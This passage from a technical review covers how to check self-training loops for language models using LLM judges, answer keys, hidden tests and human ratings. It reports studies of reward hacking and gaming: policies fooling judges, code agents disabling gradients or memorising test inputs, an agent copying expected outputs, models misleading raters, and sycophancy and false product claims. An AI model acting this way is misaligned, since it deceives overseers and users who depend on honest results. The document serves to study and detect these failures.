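Zhou found a more effective remedy by changing how the judge reaches its verdict. When told to solve the problem itself before scoring, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, because it could already see the policy's answer. Zhou then made the judge write down its own final answer first, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer.

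Both figures come from a set of 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. But the rate was almost the same in a test on all 1,319 problems, where the judge solved each problem before seeing the policy's answer. That judge also accepted 97% of the correct answers, so it had not simply become stricter.

This works because a wrong answer now passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The false-positive rate cannot exceed the judge's error rate, which was about 7% here, and it is usually lower because a question has many possible wrong answers. When Zhou used the blind version as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so the new reward prevented false gains but did not improve the policy.

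In this experiment, the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, which had to answer without reasoning, solved about 20%. In an ordinary loop, both might be the same model working under the same conditions. The judge's answer would then be much like one more sample from the policy, and the reward would resemble a majority vote, with the risks described in the previous section.

Writing a solution before judging doesn't help a judge that cannot do the task. In one of Zhou's programming experiments, a judge chose the best of 16 programs for each problem. When a judge with 8 billion parameters wrote its own solution first, the gap narrowed from 0.378 to 0.227. When a judge with 1.7 billion parameters did the same, its solutions were mostly wrong and the gap widened from 0.588 to 0.637.

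Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, saw both outcomes with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight short Python programs in each of 12 rounds, and each new round started from the two best programs of the previous one. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel separately ran hidden tests and counted the programs that failed them despite scoring at least 0.8.

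In one task the program had to merge intervals that overlap or touch. With an ordinary judging prompt, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed the hidden tests. The winning program wrongly merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the interval from 3 to 4. The judge identified the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to write its own solution first, no program in either run scored well but failed the hidden tests.

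In a second task, reading durations from text, the same change increased the number of such programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted malformed durations and scored only 0.667 on the hidden tests. In one run the programs ended with the same score, while the loop reported 0.99.

A small test of the judge could have revealed this in advance. Gozel asked each judge to solve each task three times and ran the hidden tests on its solutions. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task only once, so its success as a judge there may be partly due to a lucky first solution. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it all three times, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it even with the ordinary prompt. Neither model solved the duration task. Three attempts are too few for a precise estimate, but the results suggest testing a judge on the actual task before relying on its general reputation.

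### Code agents scored on hidden tests

In programming, tests that the loop has not used can serve as the known answers. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used such tests on agents that repeatedly edit a program, run it and build on the versions that score well. The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. The models' weights stayed the same, so selection alone drove the changes.

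In the first set of tasks, the agents had to speed up 43 GPU kernels, which are small programs that carry out the heavy calculations in a neural network. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation, while the hidden score measured how fast a complete model trained with it. The second set contained 10 optimisation problems, such as packing and scheduling. The agents saw results on some of the test cases, while the hidden score covered all of them. The visible score improved but the hidden score did not in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the optimisation runs. On the kernel tasks, the gap between visible and hidden success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

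The study counts all these cases as reward hacking, a broader definition than the one used here. Its hidden tasks were deliberately more demanding than the visible ones. Some cases were failed transfer, such as a kernel that runs faster in isolation but gives no benefit in a full model. Others were clearer exploits, such as disabling the gradient calculations that training needs. The percentages combine both kinds, so they are better evidence that visible gains often fail to carry over than of how often the agents exploited errors in the tests.

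Asking the agents to review their own work for signs of exploitation after every visible improvement gave mixed results. It reduced the exploitation rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the optimisation problems.

A follow-up, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), made the two sets of tests easier to compare. In its 30 programming tasks, visible tests check each feature separately, and hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, for example, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, while a hidden test might use all three in one query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One agent that was asked to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

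Scores on hidden data can also be used to select changes to an agent. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had one agent rewrite another's code and kept a rewrite only if it raised scores on data hidden from the rewritten agent. Seven of 99 rewrites passed. On kernel tasks not used for selection, the share of cases with reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%. This result came from one run and 38 test cases, and it is unclear which rewrites caused the drop. The separate kernel tasks were necessary because the scores used to choose rewrites were no longer an independent measure of progress.

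### What known answers leave out

The program that compares a policy's answers with the key can misread them. Wang reviewed 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, and found that the program had misread 5.7% of them. Most of the misread answers came from one policy whose answer format had drifted during training, so the errors could be mistaken for exploitation. A match with the key also confirms only the final answer, which a policy can reach through faulty reasoning.

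The system being tested must also have no access to the answer key. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an experiment in which a contract-review agent found the expected outputs and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47. The agent scored 68.1% in a sandbox without access to those outputs.

Open-ended work can have many good answers rather than a single correct one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges with and without a reference answer. The reference helped a great deal when only one answer was acceptable. With summaries, judges given a reference flagged more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically uncertain. For such work, human ratings usually have to serve as the reference. Kenton and colleagues add that persuasive or flattering answers may be harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective solution, so results from mathematics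 could understate the problem.

Even for tasks with definite answers, a developer who had the answer to every problem could simply train on those answers. Developers therefore have to audit the judge on a sample and assume that it behaves similarly on other problems. This assumption can fail badly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge prompt tuned on 15 cases agreed with human labels on 80% of those cases, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 software repositories.

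## What can held-out human ratings show?

When a task has no answer key, people's comparisons of answers can serve as the reference. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They paid people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and then trained a policy to score well with that model.

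People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with this method to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, letting each move further from the starting model. When people compared these policies' summaries with human-written ones, their preference for the policies' summaries rose at first and then fell. Under the heaviest optimisation, people tended to like summaries less when the reward was higher. Gao and colleagues later studied the same effect with a simulated rater in place of people.

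### Designing the comparison

Stiennon and colleagues could see the decline because they collected new ratings for each policy. A developer can do the same after every round of self-training by sampling answers from that round's checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) on prompts the loop has never used. Raters compare each answer with one from a fixed earlier model, in random order and without knowing which is which. The checkpoint's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins.

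The earlier model used for comparison has to stay the same, because a 55% win rate against last week's checkpoint isn't equivalent to a 55% win rate against this week's. It also helps to record answer length. The summarisation policies had learned to write longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered people's preference for them by about 5 percentage points.

The judge should score the same pairs that people rate. The developer can then compare the judge's win rate with the human win rate in every round and see whether the gap is growing. Agreement between the judge and people can fall quickly as the policy changes. ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts words shared with a reference summary, agreed with people on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from imitation-trained models. On summaries from a policy trained with human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, which is chance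 level.

However, the level of agreement is a poor measure of bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate a win rate by up to 15 points if all its errors favour the same side. It is also unrealistic to aim for 100% agreement, because people disagree with each other. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons.

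### How many ratings it takes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the win rate has changed between two checkpoints, each with its own independent ratings. With a win rate near 50%, the number of ratings needed for each checkpoint is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (change in win rate)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of the stated size. Detecting a 5-point change takes about 1,570 ratings per checkpoint and a 10-point change about 390, since halving the change quadruples the number of ratings needed.

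At three minutes per rating, detecting a 5-point change between two checkpoints takes about 157 hours of work. Rater error increases the work required. If raters pick the better answer only 80% of the time, a true change of 5 points shows up as 3 points, and the developer needs about 4,360 ratings per checkpoint. The calculation assumes that each rating is for a different prompt. Ten people rating the same pair give a more reliable verdict on that pair, but much less information about the policy than if each rated a different pair.

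Raters can instead compare the new checkpoint directly with the previous one, which requires fewer ratings, about 785 in total to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%. But a series of such comparisons doesn't measure every checkpoint against the same baseline, so a developer who relies on them can miss a slow decline over several rounds.

### Correcting many judge verdicts with a few ratings

Judge verdicts are easy to collect in large numbers, so they can supplement a small set of human ratings. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that a small set of human labels gives a noisy estimate, while a large set of judge verdicts gives a biased one. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) combine the two. They measure the average error of the automatic predictions on the human-labelled items, then subtract it from the average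 prediction on the unlabelled items.

Suppose people rate 400 pairs and prefer the new checkpoint in 55% of them. The judge prefers it in 63% of the same pairs, and in 64% of another 2,000 pairs that nobody has rated. The judge's average error is 8 points, so the corrected win rate is

0.64 − (0.63 − 0.55) = 0.56.

The gain in precision depends on how closely the judge agrees with human raters on individual pairs. If they disagree on 20% of the pairs, the 95% interval is ±4.8 points, barely narrower than the ±4.9 points from the human ratings alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Here the best weight is about one half, which narrows the interval to ±4.1 points. The 2,000 extra judge verdicts then add as much precision as about 170 more human ratings would.

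Better methods cannot improve on this much. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when the ratings come from a simple random sample, no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of human ratings by more than

1 / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For a win rate near 50% and a judge that errs equally in both directions, r is twice the agreement rate minus one. A judge with 80% agreement can then multiply the ratings by at most 1.56, and one with 85% agreement by 1.96. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark with expert ratings, the limit stayed below two for every model.

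They also prove that the limit is at most two whenever the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This condition often holds in self-training, where the judge and the policy may be the same model. Larger savings are possible if judging is much easier than doing the task.

### Why the correction needs new ratings every round

The basic form of prediction-powered inference assumes that the rated and unrated answers come from the same distribution, but training shifts that distribution toward answers that the judge overrates.

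Zhou's experiment with grade-school maths, described in the previous section, gives an idea of the possible error. Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. With these rates, a developer can convert a pass rate into an estimate of accuracy:

accuracy = (pass rate − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651).

After training, the pass rate was 0.938, so the formula gives an accuracy of 0.92, but the true accuracy was about 0.20. Subtracting the original gap of 0.51 from the new pass rate gives 0.43, still more than twice the true accuracy. Both corrections were exact for the starting policy but became wrong because training raised the judge's false-positive rate.

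Reusing a judge's error rates from one model to correct its scores for another can reverse their ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. When Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on one model and used them for both, the corrected estimates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14 to 15 points, about three times the true gap. Each new model therefore needs its own labels, but these do not fully correct for a weak judge.

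The method also requires that the judge's predictions do not depend on the labels used to correct them, so a judge retrained on this round's ratings needs other ratings for its correction. Most versions of the method assume that earlier results do not affect which pairs people rate next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where earlier results do affect that choice.

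*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* illustrates the danger of using the same labels to tune a judge and to check it. The judge agreed with the labels on 80% of the tuning cases but 51.9% of the full set. Much of that drop could be chance, since the 80% comes from 12 matches out of 15, which is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%.

Also, senior engineers had scored only the 15 software directories in the full set that were used for tuning. A strong model tuned to imitate the engineers had scored the other 39. If the judge still matched 12 of the first 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of those mismatches may be the labelling model's errors. The result is good evidence that 80% was too optimistic, but it doesn't show how often the judge would agree with engineers on new code.

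### When the raters are fooled

All of this assumes that people can recognise a better answer when they see one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the assumption on tasks where they knew the correct answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general method that the summarisation project used.)

In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The raters, who earned more for correct verdicts, judged outputs from before and after training for 250 questions per task, without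 knowing which version of the model had produced them.

Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate the raters' habit of trying a few simple cases. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of arguments for answers to such questions and the other on general human preferences between chatbot responses.

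| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Raters' false-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

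Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but raters approved more of them because they accepted more wrong ones. The trained reading model produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, and its wrong programs could pass every test a rater thought of.

By the sample-size formula above, 250 independent ratings per version are enough to reliably detect a change of about 12.5 points, so two of the three increases in approval are too small to be convincing on their own. The evidence on rater error is stronger, with between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, making more mistakes when judging the trained model's output. The raters tried at least as hard as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers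 spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model's accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. The training program had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score only how plausible an argument sounded.

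They repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages. As the reward rose, accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result is evidently fragile. Wen and colleagues replied that human evaluators realistically have limited information, but their paper had not mentioned these limits.

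The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two setups. Whatever caused the change in the outputs, paid raters working blind accepted many more wrong answers after training than before. If people's false-positive rate can rise during training, a rising human win rate is not proof of improvement.

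### A product launch that user ratings supported

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where ratings from real users were misleading. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

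Before the launch, the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later. It later called the launch the wrong decision and said it would let qualitative concerns block a release even when user tests look good.

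The user test was a poor reference partly because it was too similar to the reward. OpenAI's user tests measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. Testing with different users and new conversations could not remove a weakness that both sets of ratings shared. OpenAI also had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. The case doesn't show that expert impressions are generally more reliable, because OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

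### More time, experts, tools and later outcomes

Giving raters more time could make their ratings more accurate. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so the readers in the study by Wen and colleagues could only skim the passage. Groups of three to five people working without a time limit produced the correct answers, which suggests that careful readers could have done much better. But at 15 minutes each, the 3,140 ratings needed to detect a 5-point change between two checkpoints would take 785 hours.

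Training the raters also helps. In an earlier summarisation project, the paid labellers had approved summaries that the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback, and their labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Labelling the whole dataset took thousands of hours. A developer with a smaller budget could have experts re-rate a random part of each round's sample to check whether the ordinary raters' errors are increasing.

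Tools help raters if they provide checks that the policy has not learned to pass. The programmers rating the code could run it, but they wrote only a few simple tests, and the policy had trained on a reward that imitated such tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, yet was easier to recognise as wrong.

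Raters can also wait to see how an answer turns out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products and a customer who didn't. A language model played the customer, chose whether to buy and rated the service. The true value of the advice was −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 if the customer bought a suitable product, with 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

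When the customer rated the assistant immediately, training raised satisfaction while the true value fell below zero. For example, the assistant learned to claim falsely that a television had 8K resolution. Training raised both satisfaction and true value when the customer gave the rating after finding out whether the purchase met the requirement. A separate study with human participants found that the assistant trained on these delayed ratings gave better results and left people more satisfied.

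The delayed rating works because the assistant's description of a television cannot change the television's actual resolution. This method is easiest to use where outcomes arrive quickly and can be checked, as in shopping. The outcome of medical or career advice may take years and depend on many other things, so a developer deciding whether to keep this week's checkpoint still has to rely on what raters can establish now.

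## How long do gains last when a model trains on its own preferences?

New human ratings for every round are expensive, so developers often have the model supply the preferences and train it on them, usually with iterative direct preference optimization (DPO). In published experiments, most of the improvement comes in the first two or three rounds, and then scores level off or fall. The usual benchmarks can't show why, because a language model also grades the answers on those.

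### How iterative DPO works

The policy writes several answers to each prompt and the judge scores them. The developer pairs the highest-scoring answer (the chosen answer) with the lowest-scoring one (the rejected answer), and drops the prompt if their scores are equal. In the baker's example, the chosen answer would be the tidy one with the slip and the rejected answer would be the one that breaks off halfway, so training would use neither of the correct answers.

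DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, in which each answer's probability depends on its reward. Solving that formula for the reward gives

reward = β × ln(policy's probability / reference model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO needs no separate reward model. It trains the policy to minimise

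loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]),

where π is the policy's probability for an answer, π_ref is the reference model's, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss uses only the order of the judge's scores, so a 5 against a 4 counts as much as a 5 against a 0.

At the start of a round, the policy and the reference are the same model, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. The bracket is then 5, σ(0.5) is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The weight on each update, 1 − σ, has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38, so updates get smaller as the policy moves away from the reference.

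The new policy then becomes the reference for the next round, as described in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024). This returns the weight to 0.50. It also means the penalty limits how far the policy moves in one round, but not how far it drifts from the original model over many rounds.

### The founding experiment

Yuan and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in January 2024. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. This produced M1, which graded its own answers out of 5, and two rounds of DPO then produced M2 and M3. The paper's three "iterations" therefore include only two rounds of training on the model's own preferences. The loop also relied on two outside models. A fixed chat model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2, from another company, compared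 checkpoints to decide when to stop each round.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with an answer of its own.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Answer length relative to M1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
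| Accuracy on grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy on science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Accuracy on factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled, but accuracy on these three tests with known answers fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues had expected little or no gain on the tests because their training prompts had little to do with them. The declines are therefore weak evidence of exploitation, although they show that the improvement was not general.

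The model also seemed to become a better judge. But the test used a fixed set of human-written answers, so it doesn't show how well M3 judged its own, longer answers.

In a small human evaluation, Yuan and colleagues compared each model with a baseline on 50 prompts, and three of them rated every pair of answers blind. Later models had a larger advantage, which matched GPT-4's judgments. With 50 pairs, however, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and answer length may have swayed the human raters too. The paper left open whether reward hacking could occur in the loop.

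### Where the gains stop

Chen and colleagues continued to a third round of DPO on self-generated preferences and compared two ways for a model to judge itself. One was a prompt asking for a score out of 5, as in the founding experiment. The other was their own method, DICE, which uses the reward formula above to score an answer by how much more probable it is under the current model than under the previous reference model. DICE also penalises length and mixes in some of the GPT-4-labelled preference data from the model's original DPO training. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for differences in answer length.

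| Model and judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prompted scores | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, prompted scores | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, DICE | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |

All four runs ended below their best score, and one ended below its starting point. With 805 prompts, a difference of up to about 4 points between two results near 20% could be due to chance. The rise from 20.3 to 21.8 is therefore weak evidence of improvement, while the fall to 16.9 is less likely to be chance. The peaks may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers used AlpacaEval 2 results to choose some training settings.

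Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the fall. A later experiment is consistent with this. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B new prompts in each of four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Its length-controlled win rate started at 8.7% and rose to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% over the four rounds. But the two experiments differed in other ways, including the base model and how it had learned to judge.

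Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that self-rewarding runs out of useful pairs. A DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers the probability of the rejected one. If the model represents the two answers almost identically, these effects nearly cancel. They prove that the difference between the two effects is at most a constant times the distance between the answers' internal representations. In their experiment, the representations became more alike, and the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its initial size. They attribute this to a loss of diversity during training.

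The proposed remedy takes the chosen and rejected answers from different points in training. The rejected answer can come from the initial model if its worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which supplies the chosen answer if one of its answers scores higher than the current model's best. The current model then trains on the improved pairs. After two such rounds, which take about as much computation as four ordinary ones, the model reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9%.

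Accuracy on problems with known answers improved much less than the win rate, which more than tripled. On GSM8K, accuracy was 53.0% before self-training, 55.0% after four ordinary rounds and 56.3% with the new method. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the figures were 22.0%, 23.8% and 26.2%. The new method could also reinforce bad habits. If the rejected answer comes from the initial model and the chosen one from a later model, they differ in every habit the model has acquired in between, including any that only raise the judge's ratings.

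*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also found that self-generated pairs are unusually alike, with an average similarity of 0.86 compared with 0.64 for pairs from other models. But it draws a different conclusion, suggesting that such similar answers are hard for the judge to rank, and that forcing the policy to separate them produces updates that are too large and favour longer, less informative answers. Neither paper directly tests its explanation against the other's.

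Other recent loops show a similar pattern, including some with measures that do not depend on a judge's taste:

- *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model on preferences between its own rewritten proofs. Most of the improvement came within two or three rounds, and later rounds levelled off or got worse. One of its measures was proof length, which a program can simply count.
- *Better, Faster* (2026) ran several methods for five rounds and measured accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Two of them, STaR and ReST-EM, rose and then fell, while the paper's own method continued to improve by smaller and smaller steps. These methods fine-tune on selected answers instead of using DPO.
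- *LegalDrill* (2026) ran four rounds and found most of the gains in the first two, but a language model graded the legal reasoning.

STaR and ReST-EM normally select solutions by whether they reach the known answer, so the MedQA result shows that performance can rise and then fall even without a judge that the policy could exploit. The paper suggests that overfitting to easy examples is the cause.

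### What a win rate measures

A higher score on AlpacaEval 2 could come from better answers, or from answers that suit preferences shared by the judge used in training and the judge used in the benchmark. The second explanation is hard to rule out because Zhou found that wrong answers optimized to fool one judge also fooled others.

The best-known shared preference is for longer answers. Shen and colleagues trained one model on existing answers and another on its own answers, with the same reward model ranking both sets. The second model's raw win rate was 8.8 points higher, but its answers were 35% longer. Controlling for length reduced its advantage to 2.9 points. Further rounds of training made answers even longer.

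Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the benchmark judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the prompt's difficulty. Then they set the length term to zero. Suppose the model term is −1.0 and the length term adds 0.6 on a typical prompt. Ignoring difficulty, the raw win rate is σ(−0.4), or 40%, and the length-controlled rate is σ(−1.0), or 27%.

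Correcting for length removes much of the effect. Asking one GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. But that correlation is across different companies' models, so it doesn't show that the benchmark can track successive rounds of one model trained to score well with a similar judge.

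Length-controlled win rates still depend somewhat on answer length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's rate varied from 23% to 29%, without any further training, depending on how long it was told to make its answers. That range is wider than the self-judging Llama model's five-point fall in round three.

Length control also leaves judges' other preferences in place. Dubois and colleagues mention a preference for lists and for a model's own outputs, but say their method could adjust for these only if someone added them to the regression. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked judges to score correctness, style and other criteria separately, and found that the style score tracked the overall verdict almost perfectly. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), assertiveness predicted judges' preferences better than verbosity did. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024)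 achieved an 86.5% length-controlled win rate by giving the same specially crafted answer to every prompt. A training loop is unlikely to find that trick, but it shows that an answer can get a high win rate without being useful.

Developers can also control length inside the loop. In the first round of DICE, the chosen answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones before Chen and colleagues added a length penalty. When training excluded the GPT-4-labelled preference data, this penalty raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4%, so some of the extra length was evidently useful. Scores out of 5 from a prompted judge needed no penalty, which suggests that the bias towards length depends on the kind of judge.

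### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for the early gains. In their model, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the policy itself gives it. They call the policy's most likely answer its "optimal response" and prove that, after T rounds with n pairs each, the share of prompts on which this answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most roughly

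1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

κ₀ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer. The second term in the bracket contains κ₀ and shrinks every round, by a factor of about 3.3 if n is 10,000 and c is 0.01. The bound therefore predicts rapid early progress followed by a plateau.

The proof assumes that the set of possible policies contains the ideal one for each update, and that in every round the most likely answer has a probability of at least c and leads the runner-up by at least γ in log-probability. These assumptions suit short final answers better than long text. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. With that value for c, the bound is far greater than 1 and so guarantees nothing.

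None of the assumptions rules out exploitation. The bound doesn't include real quality, and the "optimal response" can be wrong. For example, if the policy's most likely answer to the baker's problem is 32, the theorem describes how the policy becomes certain of 32. He and colleagues derived the same sharpening for majority votes. The theory also doesn't cover the prompted judge that Yuan and colleagues used, whose scores need not follow the policy's own probabilities.

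### Three causes of a plateau

If a score stops rising, the policy may have run out of informative pairs, the judge may no longer distinguish good answers from better ones, or the policy may be raising the judge's scores without improving its answers. A developer can tell these cases apart by scoring all the sampled answers for some of the round's prompts with a held-out reference and comparing the results with the judge's scores.

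| Cause | Reference scores of answers to one prompt | Judge's scores for the same answers | Proxy score over rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing training signal | Nearly equal | Nearly equal | Flat |
| Saturated judge | Different | Nearly equal, with many ties | Flat |
| Exploitation | Different | Different, but often in the wrong order | Rising while the reference is flat or falling |

When Yuan and colleagues left out the examples of grading, the model often failed to give a valid score, and its valid scores mostly clustered at 4. The first round yielded only 541 usable pairs, compared with 3,964 in the main experiment. Chen and colleagues likewise suspect that whole-number scores were too coarse to rank Llama-3-8B's better answers. Later methods such as Meta-Rewarding and CREAM try to improve the judge or make its rewards more consistent.

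Wang and colleagues measured a shrinking gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for chosen and rejected answers. The answers may have been equally good, or GPT-4o-mini might not have been able to tell them apart either. Both ordinary self-rewarding and the new method scored higher when a separate 13-billion-parameter judge replaced self-judging, which suggests that self-judging partly limited the gains. But those higher scores came from another language model, GPT-4o.

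A vanishing signal also fits the DICE experiment poorly. If the updates had become negligible, the policy should have barely changed, but three of the four runs lost about 5 to 7 points of length-corrected win rate in round three. Their raw win rates also fell, so the length correction alone does not explain the drop. Overfitting to the repeated prompts, noisy preferences and exploitation are all possible explanations, and the win rates cannot distinguish between them.

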